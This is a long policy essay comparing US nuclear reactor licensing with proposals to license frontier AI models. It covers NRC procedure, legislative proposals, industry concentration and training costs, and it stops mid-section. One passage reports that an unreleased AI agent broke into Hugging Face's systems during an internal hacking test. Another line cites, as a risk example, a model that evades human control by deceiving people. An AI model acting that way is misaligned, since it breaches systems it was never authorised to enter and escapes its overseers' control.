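# Structural similarities that favour nuclear-style licensing of frontier AI

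## How a reactor is licensed and what a licence for AI would mean

Nuclear-style licensing of frontier AI would bar companies from training or releasing the most capable AI systems until a public authority has examined the evidence for their safety and given permission. The proposal is modelled on civilian nuclear power in the United States, where a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors and radioactive materials, before it may build or run a reactor. Supporters point to features the two industries seem to share, above all a small chance of a very large accident. Opponents answer that an AI model is software with countless uses and has little in common with a power station.

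"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the systems that companies build on them. Developers train each model on a vast body of text and other data, and people then use it to write, program, translate or plan. A licence is a permission that the law requires before an activity starts. A public authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Under nuclear-style licensing, the applicant must also show that its activity is safe enough and remains subject to inspection afterwards.

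### From application to operation

Congress laid down the reactor licensing procedure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. A company that wants a reactor applies in writing and under oath, setting out its technical and financial qualifications, the kind, amount and source of the nuclear material it will use, and the plant's location and characteristics. The core of the application is the safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant and argues that it is safe. According to *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023), a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, applicants can spend many hundreds of millions of dollars on the tests, analyses and documents, on top of many tens of millions in Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees.

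NRC staff then analyse the applicant's claims independently and send back detailed questions. They can end the review if the applicant doesn't answer adequately, as the NRC did with a very small reactor from the company Oklo, though it left Oklo free to apply again. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also reviews each application for a construction permit or an operating licence, and its report is public except for classified parts.

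The public has a formal role in licensing. Before the NRC licenses a commercial plant, it must announce the application in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, once a week for four weeks, then wait another four weeks. It must hold a hearing on every construction permit for a commercial reactor, even if nobody objects. It must hold one on the later operating licence only if somebody whose interests the plant may affect asks for it. A panel of administrative judges, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, hears challenges to the staff's proposed decision. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and potentially to a federal court of appeals.

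The NRC may license a reactor to operate only if it finds that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring a positive finding of this kind before a reactor runs. Doubt therefore counts against the applicant, because the plant cannot start without the finding. The standard does not require zero risk. The NRC uses the phrase "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, and the Act does not define either phrase numerically.

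A company can reach that finding by two routes. Under the older one, called Part 50 after the relevant NRC regulation, the company first obtains a construction permit. The NRC examines the site closely at this stage but needs only a general description of the design. The company then applies for an operating licence, usually while it builds, and must hold that licence before it loads fuel. By 2023 the NRC had licensed every US power reactor this way except two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The weakness of this route is that the regulator may demand costly changes to a reactor that is nearly finished.

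The NRC created the other route, Part 52, in the late 1980s to reduce that risk. A combined licence covers both construction and operation. It lists in advance the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform and the criteria that the finished plant must meet, and the NRC checks that the plant meets them before fuel is loaded. At least 180 days before fuel loading, the agency announces the planned start. Neighbours then have 60 days to ask for a hearing, but they must show evidence that the plant misses one of the criteria and say what the safety consequence would be. Vendors can also settle questions early, for instance by having a reactor design certified, and any later applicant can then cite the certification for a new site. However, approval tends to freeze the design. At Vogtle, where the two new reactors used a combined licence, the builders had to change the design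 during construction, which contributed to long delays and a large budget overrun.

The NRC keeps its power over a reactor after it starts. It can change the terms of a licence through later rules, and it can order changes to a running plant if adequate protection requires them or if the benefits justify the cost. Under the U.S. Code it can also revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for a breach of the licence or of NRC rules, or because of new facts that would have justified refusing the licence at the start. The last ground matters most for the comparison with AI, because it lets the regulator withdraw permission if the evidence behind it no longer holds up. After revocation the NRC may take back the nuclear material, and if the public needs the electricity it can have someone run the plant in the meantime. A company cannot sell its licence without the NRC's written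 consent.

The NRC is rewriting its rules. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision", and on 1 July 2026 it proposed a 553-page rule with 17 sets of changes to how it sites, licenses and oversees plants. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal keeps the "reasonable assurance" standard, and the NRC's chairman expects the commission to take up a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

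### Lighter rules than a licence

A licence would require a company to get an authority's approval before offering a new frontier model to the public. Other kinds of rule do not require that approval. Under a registration rule, the company tells an authority that the model exists, supplies some basic facts and goes ahead. A disclosure rule requires it to publish more, or give more to the government, such as the results of its safety tests. If the law requires an audit, an outside examiner compares the company's practices with a standard and reports on them. Liability law lets the company release the model but makes it pay if somebody later proves harm.

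*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early case for licensing frontier models, with 24 contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also describes a middle course, in which the law makes safety standards binding and a supervisory authority can investigate companies, fine them, name offenders publicly and, in serious cases, bar them from the market. The paper describes such enforcement as punishment after the fact and a licence as the more preventive tool, already used in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

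In practice, a reactor licence comes with other rules. The applicant discloses a great deal in its application, submits to inspection and carries insurance. Whether AI needs a licence therefore depends on what the power to withhold permission would add once disclosure, audit and liability rules were in place.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports on a draft bill that the AI company was circulating in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep up a security programme. Washington could block a model if there were an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, but only with a judge's approval. A developer could therefore release a model unless the government persuaded a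 judge to block it, whereas a company cannot start a reactor until it has persuaded the NRC. Where the evidence is clear, the two arrangements may well lead to the same result. Where nobody knows how dangerous a model is, it could be released under the bill but not under reactor-style licensing, and frontier AI may produce a good many cases of that kind.

A government can also hold a model back without a licensing statute. According to the same report, in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's framework for AI models a "de facto" licensing system that the administration had not made public by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A reactor applicant, by contrast, can read the rules in advance, ask for a hearing and go to court.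 If licensing has merits as a form of regulation, some of them come from these procedural protections, which an informal power to block a model does not provide.

### Training, deployment or the company

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, one with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. They leave out narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because more targeted law can deal with those. They concede that their definition is not precise enough for a regulator, and suggest as a first approximation that the rules cover models trained with computing power above some very high threshold.

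Once the law has settled which models need a licence, it must also settle when a developer needs one. Anderljung and colleagues discuss two options. Under a deployment licence, which would work roughly as drug approval does, a developer could train a model freely but could not release it widely until it had shown that the model met safety standards. A development licence would be needed before training, and could require good security against theft and sound internal practices. They give several reasons for adding this earlier check to the later one. Outsiders may steal a model, or staff may leak it, before release. Developers try models out on paid testers and use them internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on general sale. A regulator that watches training also learns more about the technology.

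The worry about unreleased models has since proved justified. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test of the agent's hacking skills and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A licence required only for public release would not have covered that model.

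The AI licences for training and deployment correspond only loosely to the reactor permits for construction and operation. A reactor under construction has no fuel in it and can't release radiation, so the NRC can look at a general description first and leave the hard questions for later. A model acquires its capabilities during training, and its developer can use it as soon as it works, or even before training ends. If the harm can begin in the laboratory, the thorough review has to come earlier than it does for a reactor, when the developer itself may not know what the model will be able to do. The design certification may be a closer parallel, since a developer trains a model once and then runs thousands of copies of it.

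Anderljung and colleagues add in a footnote that the law could license the entity instead of the activity. In the European Union, for example, a bank needs a licence to operate, which its supervisor can withdraw. An AI company would hold one licence for all its frontier work, and the authority would judge its management, security and safety procedures. That would suit an industry that changes its products every few months, though the authority would learn less about any particular model. The NRC also assesses the applicant when it licenses a reactor, considering its finances, technical competence and character.

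The group set out these options in detail but did not call for immediate licensing. It thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It also thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

### From Altman's testimony to Khanna's agency

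The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license AI work beyond a given level of capability and could revoke the licence. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said something similar soon afterwards. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, also wanted a licensing regime, with limits on sharing the most capable models and security guarantees before their release. The public seemed open to the idea. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported advance approval for certain AI systems, similar to drug regulation, and a later poll that put support at 70 percent.

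The best-known early objection came from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argued that such licences had come to protect the firms that held them by shutting out everyone else. He also thought that licensing the largest developers would miss the many smaller models that anyone can download. He still called Altman's plan two-thirds right, because he also wanted binding standards and a specialised agency to enforce them, but he rejected licensing.

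Federal policy then moved away from Altman's proposal, at least formally. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the order expressly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or advance clearance.

The nuclear comparison became prominent in September 2026, after a researcher leaving Anthropic warned publicly that the leading companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, responded with five demands (Khanna, 2026): a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", certification of a model's containment before release, liability with compulsory insurance, whistleblower protection together with oversight hearings, and criminal penalties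 for releasing a model without certification. Making it a crime to release an uncertified model would make certification a licence to deploy, although he did not use the word licence. Later that month he announced a bill that would also place independent auditors inside every frontier developer, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

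In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) noted that the United States has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and argued that it needs a commission for AI too. Ideally, he wrote, it would have five members and be independent of the president, although he doubted that recent Supreme Court rulings would allow that independence. He added that such a body could be weak or extraordinarily powerful. His proposal commits him to less than a call for licensing would, because an agency modelled on the NRC need not issue licences. Support for such an agency is often mistaken for support for licensing. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* found dozens of lawmakers promoting new AI proposals that month, but little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass any. By late November, several bills on frontier AI were before Congress.

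### Power plants and weapons

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is not about power stations, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined terms such as "arms control" or "nuclear governance" with "artificial intelligence". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she kept. She included only works that focused on AI risks or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations for AI. The last condition probably tilts the sample towards writers who find the comparison useful, because those who reject it outright have fewer recommendations to make.

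Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One group looks at the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the failed 1946 plan for international control. Another borrows from Cold War strategy, for example by adapting mutual assured destruction to rival AI powers. A third considers international bodies and treaties, most often using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Only the fourth deals with safety regulation inside a country. Hatz calls this area relatively new and cites just seven works in it, several of which also draw on aviation, medicines or finance. Their recommendations include a single outside oversight body, incident reporting and liability rules modelled on nuclear ones. The recommendation closest to nuclear-style licensing is "affirmative safety", which requires the developer to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

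Authors throughout the literature cite broad similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both could transform society, have civilian and military uses, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, matter strategically and could do harm on a global scale. Apart from the scale of harm, these similarities have little to do with why a country licenses its nuclear power plants, since an invention can be strategically vital and come from a breakthrough without needing a licence.

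Authors also point out differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is intangible and develops very fast, private companies lead it whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and the world has no shared sense of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. The points about state control and Hiroshima concern the bomb. Civilian reactors in the United States have private owners who apply for licences much as an AI company would, and a domestic licensing law needs a majority in one legislature, not agreement among rival powers. Intangibility and speed do apply to the comparison with power plants, and may matter even more there, because reactor licensing copes badly with a design that changes along the way.

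Some of the harms people fear from AI resemble the spread of nuclear weapons more than the failure of a power plant, so the two should not be separated too sharply. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, for example, has not malfunctioned the way a reactor does. The Atomic Energy Act covers both kinds of danger by requiring the NRC to find a reactor consistent with "the common defense and security" as well as with public health and safety. Still, the weapons regime works mainly through treaties between states and control over materials, while the power-plant regime works through a domestic authority that judges one applicant at a time. The case for licensing frontier AI draws on the domestic regime, so evidence about arms races or the International Atomic Energy Agency has little bearing on it.

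### The form of the argument

Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, since it supplies concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically possible. That defence is fair for much of the literature she reviews, but it cannot help somebody who wants to transfer a particular legal instrument from one industry to the other. As she says herself, direct transfer demands close similarity. The argument for an AI licence runs like this:

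1. A certain feature of nuclear power makes licensing suitable for reactors.
2. Frontier AI has the same feature.
3. So licensing suits frontier AI.

Sharing a feature with reactors does not by itself show that frontier AI should be licensed. The feature might justify licensing reactors only in combination with others that AI lacks, or other responses to it might also be adequate. For each feature on the list, we therefore need to ask whether it is true of frontier AI, whether it explains why the United States licenses reactors, and whether it favours a licence over a lighter rule.

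Both industries deal in enormous amounts of electricity, but that does not explain why reactors are licensed. Radioactive fuel explains a great deal about reactor licensing but has no counterpart in software. Advocates most easily skip the last question, which is whether a shared hazard calls for a licence rather than another kind of rule. The Federal Communications Commission, Wheeler's old agency, licenses broadcasters partly because radio signals can interfere with one another. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo also gave off a weak radio signal, but for the toy a technical standard was enough. The hazard alone therefore could not have determined which kind of rule applied.

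Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in four ways that favour licensing it similarly. First, few companies can afford to build a reactor or train a frontier model, so an authority would have only a few large applicants to deal with. Second, both activities carry a small or unknown chance of catastrophe, so a regulator must act before one happens. Third, much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on members of the public who had no say in the decision and whom the company might be unable to compensate. Fourth, the regulator must rely on the developer's own safety analysis, because the developer knows its system best.

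## Few developers and very large capital costs

Close supervision works only if the regulator can find every company it supervises, has enough staff to inspect them all, and has something to threaten them with. US power reactors meet these conditions unusually well. The NRC counts 94 operating reactors at 54 sites, all run by 21 parent companies. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) also counted 94 operating reactors in March 2026, in *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States*. Palisades, a retired Michigan plant, may soon become the 95th. Its owner has put fuel back into the reactor, but it was still shut down on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

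Reactors are hard to hide, and the NRC publishes a list of them with each one's distance from the nearest town, licence holder and licence expiry date. Braidwood Unit 1, for example, is 20 miles south-southwest of Joliet, Illinois, and Constellation may run it until 17 October 2046. In the 2024 fiscal year, the agency spent about 5,960 hours on inspection and assessment per operating reactor. Across 94 reactors, that is about 560,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 280 people, and a federal agency can employ that many.

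The NRC also licenses users of radioactive materials. More than 17,000 hospitals, universities and industrial firms hold such licences, and state governments handle most of them. The NRC regulates about 2,000 itself and carries out 600 to 800 inspections a year, so an inspector visits a typical holder about once every three years. Licensing can therefore cope with thousands of holders, but the near-continuous inspection that reactors get is possible because there are few of them.

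The owner of a reactor can't move it or use it for much besides making electricity. Georgia Power and its partners began building two new reactors at Vogtle in 2009 and finished the second in 2024. They expected to pay $14 billion, but Georgia Power later put the cost above $30 billion, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* reports an Associated Press figure of $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including the money that Westinghouse, the original contractor, paid to leave the project. The owners can recover that money only by selling power for decades, and they can sell power only while they hold a licence. The sums also put pressure on the regulator, because few officials would want to stop a finished $30 billion plant from starting.

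Having few companies to oversee makes every kind of rule cheaper to administer, so it doesn't explain why a reactor needs a licence. An authority that wanted only to register twenty-one easily found companies, audit them or read their test results would benefit just as much. Concentration favours licensing in particular only because the authority can threaten to refuse a licence, and that threat is stronger when a company has already spent billions on something it can't use without permission.

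### How law and cost thinned the field

The US nuclear industry began with a single operator, the government. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the NRC, describe how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private commercial use and created what they call a virtual government monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954, mostly because it feared losing the lead in civilian atomic power to Britain or the Soviet Union, Congress passed a new Act that let private companies own reactors under licence and directed the commission to "encourage widespread participation" in the technology.

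The companies hesitated because nuclear electricity was certain to cost much more than electricity from coal or oil, and nobody expected quick profits. The commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, to subsidise further research, and to lend them fuel free for seven years. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for a plant, and three of them wanted government help. So when Congress introduced reactor licences there was almost no private industry to license, and official policy was to expand it. Congress much more likely chose licensing to protect the public from radiation and to keep control of a technology with military uses, and the small number of operators cannot have been the reason.

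Licensing may since have helped to keep the numbers down, though cost appears to have mattered more in recent years. Since June 2007 the NRC has accepted 18 applications for combined licences, covering 28 large reactors. It stopped reviewing ten of the applications at the applicants' request and granted licences for 14 reactors. Only the two at Vogtle have started operating. Owners gave back the licences for six of the others, including two in South Carolina that were already under construction. The NRC rarely stood in the way, and companies usually dropped their plans themselves. But an application can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before construction starts, and late changes to an approved design add to the expense, so it is hard to separate the cost of building a reactor from the cost of licensing it.

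High costs alone have concentrated frontier AI among a few developers, without any licensing requirement. This suggests that the nuclear and AI industries do resemble each other, but for partly different reasons. It also raises the possibility that licensing would concentrate AI further.

### Who can afford the frontier

In September 2026 the leading frontier AI developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with at least one Chinese company close behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies worldwide. He thought the cost and physical scale of frontier training made the comparison with nuclear energy appealing. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a government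 approval process modelled on aircraft certification, also lists the small number of models among the features that would make such a process practical.

Training costs support the comparison with nuclear power up to a point. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of training 45 models that were among the ten largest when they were released. Counting hardware depreciation and electricity for the final training run, it found that costs had grown about 2.4 times a year. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, compared this with the cost of renting the same computing time. Rental prices gave similar growth, 2.6 times a year with a range from 2.1 to 3.2, but costs about twice as high. They consider the rental figures too high because most developers own their hardware or rent it on private terms.

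More recent estimates put the cost of the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that this record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. It about doubled each year, a little slower than the earlier trend. These figures are uncertain and exclude researchers' pay and the experiments before a final run.

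Even so, a record training run costs only a few percent of what one of the new Vogtle reactors did. Spending on data centres is comparable to spending on nuclear construction. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The 2026 total would pay for more than twenty Vogtle expansions, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Belfield reckoned that by 2030 a single frontier run might need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants generate, and total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

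A data centre is as hard to move as a reactor, but it is much less specific to the activity that worries people. The same building can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or run a bank's software. The leading developers also do not control most of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power for all purposes, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Other owners of chips have so far mostly chosen not to compete at the frontier, but some could change their minds. The leaders may still widen their lead, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

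The regulator's hold over an AI company would therefore depend less on a building than on access to customers and chips. In 2026 the US government showed that control over access to customers gives it strong influence. Anthropic's best models were suspended for three weeks in June following export controls, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, as Eastland and Cook reported in Business Standard that July. Both companies called the measures excessive but complied. They are American firms with large domestic revenues, and the government knew which companies to contact.

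A regulator could use chips to enforce licensing rules, but chips are easy to move. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes letting companies gather large numbers of chips only if they follow the rules. However, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, analysts conclude that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, a regulator that relied on chips would find them much harder to count than the NRC finds reactors.

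### Rivals a few months behind

David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that "the concentration of the industry will help" a consortium run by the AI companies themselves. His reason was that a few companies control most of the frontier market and two countries, the United States and China, dominate it. The consortium would be modelled on the peer-review institute that the nuclear industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident, and Victor sits on that institute's advisory board. His reasoning would apply equally well to a licensing agency, but he did not propose one. He also thought the advantage might not last, since new companies could learn to work at the frontier in the United States, China and elsewhere.

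Some developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the leading closed developers. Chinese developers in particular often publish such models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts the lag on hacking and other cyber tasks at four to seven months. If these estimates are right, a dangerous skill that first appears in a licensed American model will be available in an unlicensed, downloadable one within a year, and a careful licensing review might take longer than that.

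The gap may be wider than it appears from test scores. Tom's Hardware put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, only a few points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. After Artificial Analysis revised the index in September, SiliconANGLE reported a score of 44 for Kimi K3, against 53 for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also tune models to do well on known tests. A government institute's cyber evaluation is probably harder to game, which is a reason to take its longer estimate of the gap seriously.

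Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), a piece of investment research, attributes the success of Chinese open-weight models to more efficient algorithms and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires outside access to the stronger model, so delaying the release of an American model could also delay the models trained on its answers, and their lag behind American models would tend to grow with the delay. Nobody has measured how much of this catching up depends on distillation, so it would be rash to count on this effect.

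A US licence would have little hold over Moonshot or DeepSeek in China, or over Mistral in France. It could stop a foreign company from selling a service to Americans, but it would be harder to stop Americans from downloading a model's weights. The NRC has no power over Chinese reactors either, but that hardly weakens the case for its work, because most of the harm from a reactor accident falls near the reactor, although some fallout can cross borders. By contrast, a model trained in Beijing can help an attacker in Ohio as readily as one trained in San Francisco.

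David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, drew a stronger conclusion in July 2026. He called Kimi K3 a result of America "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models. Washington's restrictions on Anthropic were only about a month old when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so they can have done little to help Moonshot catch up. His point is harder to dismiss as a warning about the future, because a long review would delay American firms but not their foreign competitors.

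This weakens the case for using licensing to keep a capability out of circulation, but licensing could still serve the more modest purpose of early warning. As long as a handful of American companies reach new capabilities first, an authority that sees their models before release learns what everyone else will have a few months later. Software companies can use those months to fix the flaws that a new model is good at finding. However, a disclosure rule with a compulsory test before release would give much the same warning, and the power to refuse a licence would add only the option of making the warning period longer.

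### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The most capable model at any time is very expensive to train, but an equally capable one soon becomes affordable because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing and chips keep getting cheaper. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that can do something dangerous. The table shows what it would cost to train an equally capable model later, at two rates of improvement.

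| Time since the first run | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency grows sixfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After one year | $333 million | $167 million |
| After two years | $111 million | $28 million |
| After three years | $37 million | $5 million |

If the cost fell at the slower rate, a medium-sized company could afford the capability after three years. At the faster rate, a small start-up or a well-funded criminal group could too. If frontier costs meanwhile kept growing 2.4 times a year, the most advanced training run would cost nearly $14 billion by then.

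Both rates are rough. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or from a little over fivefold to less than twofold a year. *Certified Safe* suggests a somewhat faster rate, with algorithms improving about as quickly as the computing used in training, which grew more than fourfold a year. Sixfold is beyond the fast end of Epoch AI's range, so it is best read as a fast case in which cheaper chips add to better methods. Progress was much slower in an older example, where the computing needed to train an image classifier to the same accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

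Most of this research measures performance on general benchmarks. The cost of training a model to have a dangerous skill, such as planning an attack on a power grid, might fall more slowly if the skill depended on rare data or a great deal of practice. Developers trying to catch up need some of the leader's know-how as well as money, and the estimates leave out the cost of failed attempts. But an outsider who can download an open-weight model can skip most of the training and pay only to adapt it.

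A fixed licensing threshold would cover more and more AI models as the cost falls. The NRC does not have this problem, because no one expects a power reactor to cost a thirtieth as much three years from now. Most proposals for AI licences would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing, often 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that mark is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. If the trend continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which is more than the number of power reactors in the United States. The number of licence holders would grow more slowly, because one company may train several such models a year.

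Regulators could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, as Belfield expects, so that the rules cover only a few systems. That keeps the work manageable but frees each generation of models from the rules a few years later, whether or not they have become less dangerous. To keep regulating a particular capability, an authority would have to lower the threshold instead. If better algorithms alone tripled efficiency every year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which far more developers could manage. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

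High costs therefore make licensing most workable for capabilities that nobody has yet reached. For those, the regulator deals with a handful of companies and may have only a few large training runs to examine each year. Once a capability is two or three years old, licensing it would mean monitoring a large and growing number of developers, and the comparison with 21 nuclear operators no longer holds.

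### Whether a licence would entrench the incumbents

In 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licences partly on the grounds that training costs were falling. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they cited Falcon, then one of the best open models. Its developers had trained it on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated would cost under $1 million. At the hourly rates they quote, the cost would be between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and they expected a bulk buyer to pay near the bottom of that range or below it. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. Falcon was much weaker than GPT-4, so its cost is better evidence of how cheaply developers could follow the leaders than of how cheaply they could match them.

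Their other argument is that a working licence would concentrate the market. If only licensed companies could build the best models, a few large firms would own the technology that thousands of other products depend on. A security flaw in one model would expose every product built on it. An applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every employer using the same model. These few companies would also decide what their chatbots may discuss, and would influence the opinions of the people who talk to them. Finally, licence holders would gain influence over policy, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded the lobbying for licences in 2023 as an attempt at such regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator. They would rather see a broad mix of academics, companies and charities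 build and test the best models.

Tom Wheeler made a similar complaint about broadcasting licences, but supporters of licensing reply, fairly convincingly, that a licence need not apply to everyone. *Certified Safe* would require approval only above a large computing threshold, and Belfield points out that a company able to pay for such a training run can also afford to comply, since compliance would cost a small fraction of development. A university laboratory or a start-up adapting somebody else's model would not need approval. A licence would also not be the main barrier to newcomers at the frontier, who would need billions for a data centre anyway. Morningstar's analysts describe other advantages that the leaders are already building, including discounts on computing at scale, custom chips and a concentration of talented researchers.

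The reply is weaker for a challenger about to train its first model above the threshold. It would face the whole process at once with no experience of it, while the incumbents would have staff who had been through it several times. Delay would also hurt the challenger more if it had no older model bringing in money. Much depends on how long the review takes and what it costs. Nobody can know that before an agency exists, but reactor licensing suggests that the review could be slow and expensive.

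Exempting small firms also does nothing to prevent regulatory capture, which may even be easier when there are few companies to regulate. A regulator that oversees a handful of companies hires from them, learns from them and hears from few others. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent watchdog for AI that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. It was unclear who would fund it. The plan broadly matched one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted the industry to pay. Eastland and Cook reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, normally rivals, all praised the Hassabis plan. They may have agreed because the plan was sensible, but their agreement is also what one would expect if the largest companies thought they could live comfortably with a regulator they paid for.

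The Atomic Energy Commission is a cautionary example from nuclear licensing. Congress had told it both to promote reactors and to make them safe, and Walker and Wellock write that the two duties proved incompatible in a single agency. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The following year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The commission granted a construction permit despite the reservations of its outside safety experts, and the dispute over the plant led to a 1961 Supreme Court ruling on what the regulator must find before a reactor may run. The commission badly wanted the plant, and it issued the permit even though it had the power to refuse, very few applicants and excellent technical advice.

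## A small chance of catastrophe

In October 1966 part of the fuel in the Lake Erie reactor melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The radiation stayed inside the plant, so engineers could open the reactor, find the cause and repair it. Most industries become safer by learning from failures in this way. Carmakers recall a model whose brakes fail, and software companies patch a program after somebody breaks into it. This works as long as the harm from each mistake is tolerable, but a mistake that could kill thousands is too harmful to allow for the sake of learning from it.

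A tail risk is a very harmful outcome with a low or unknown probability. The first unmistakable sign of danger may be the catastrophe itself, so a regulator hoping to prevent it must judge the activity on other evidence before the activity starts. Requiring permission in advance is a response to this problem.

### What a clean record can prove

Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since late 2022, and nobody has traced mass deaths to an AI model. Simple arithmetic shows how reassuring that record is.

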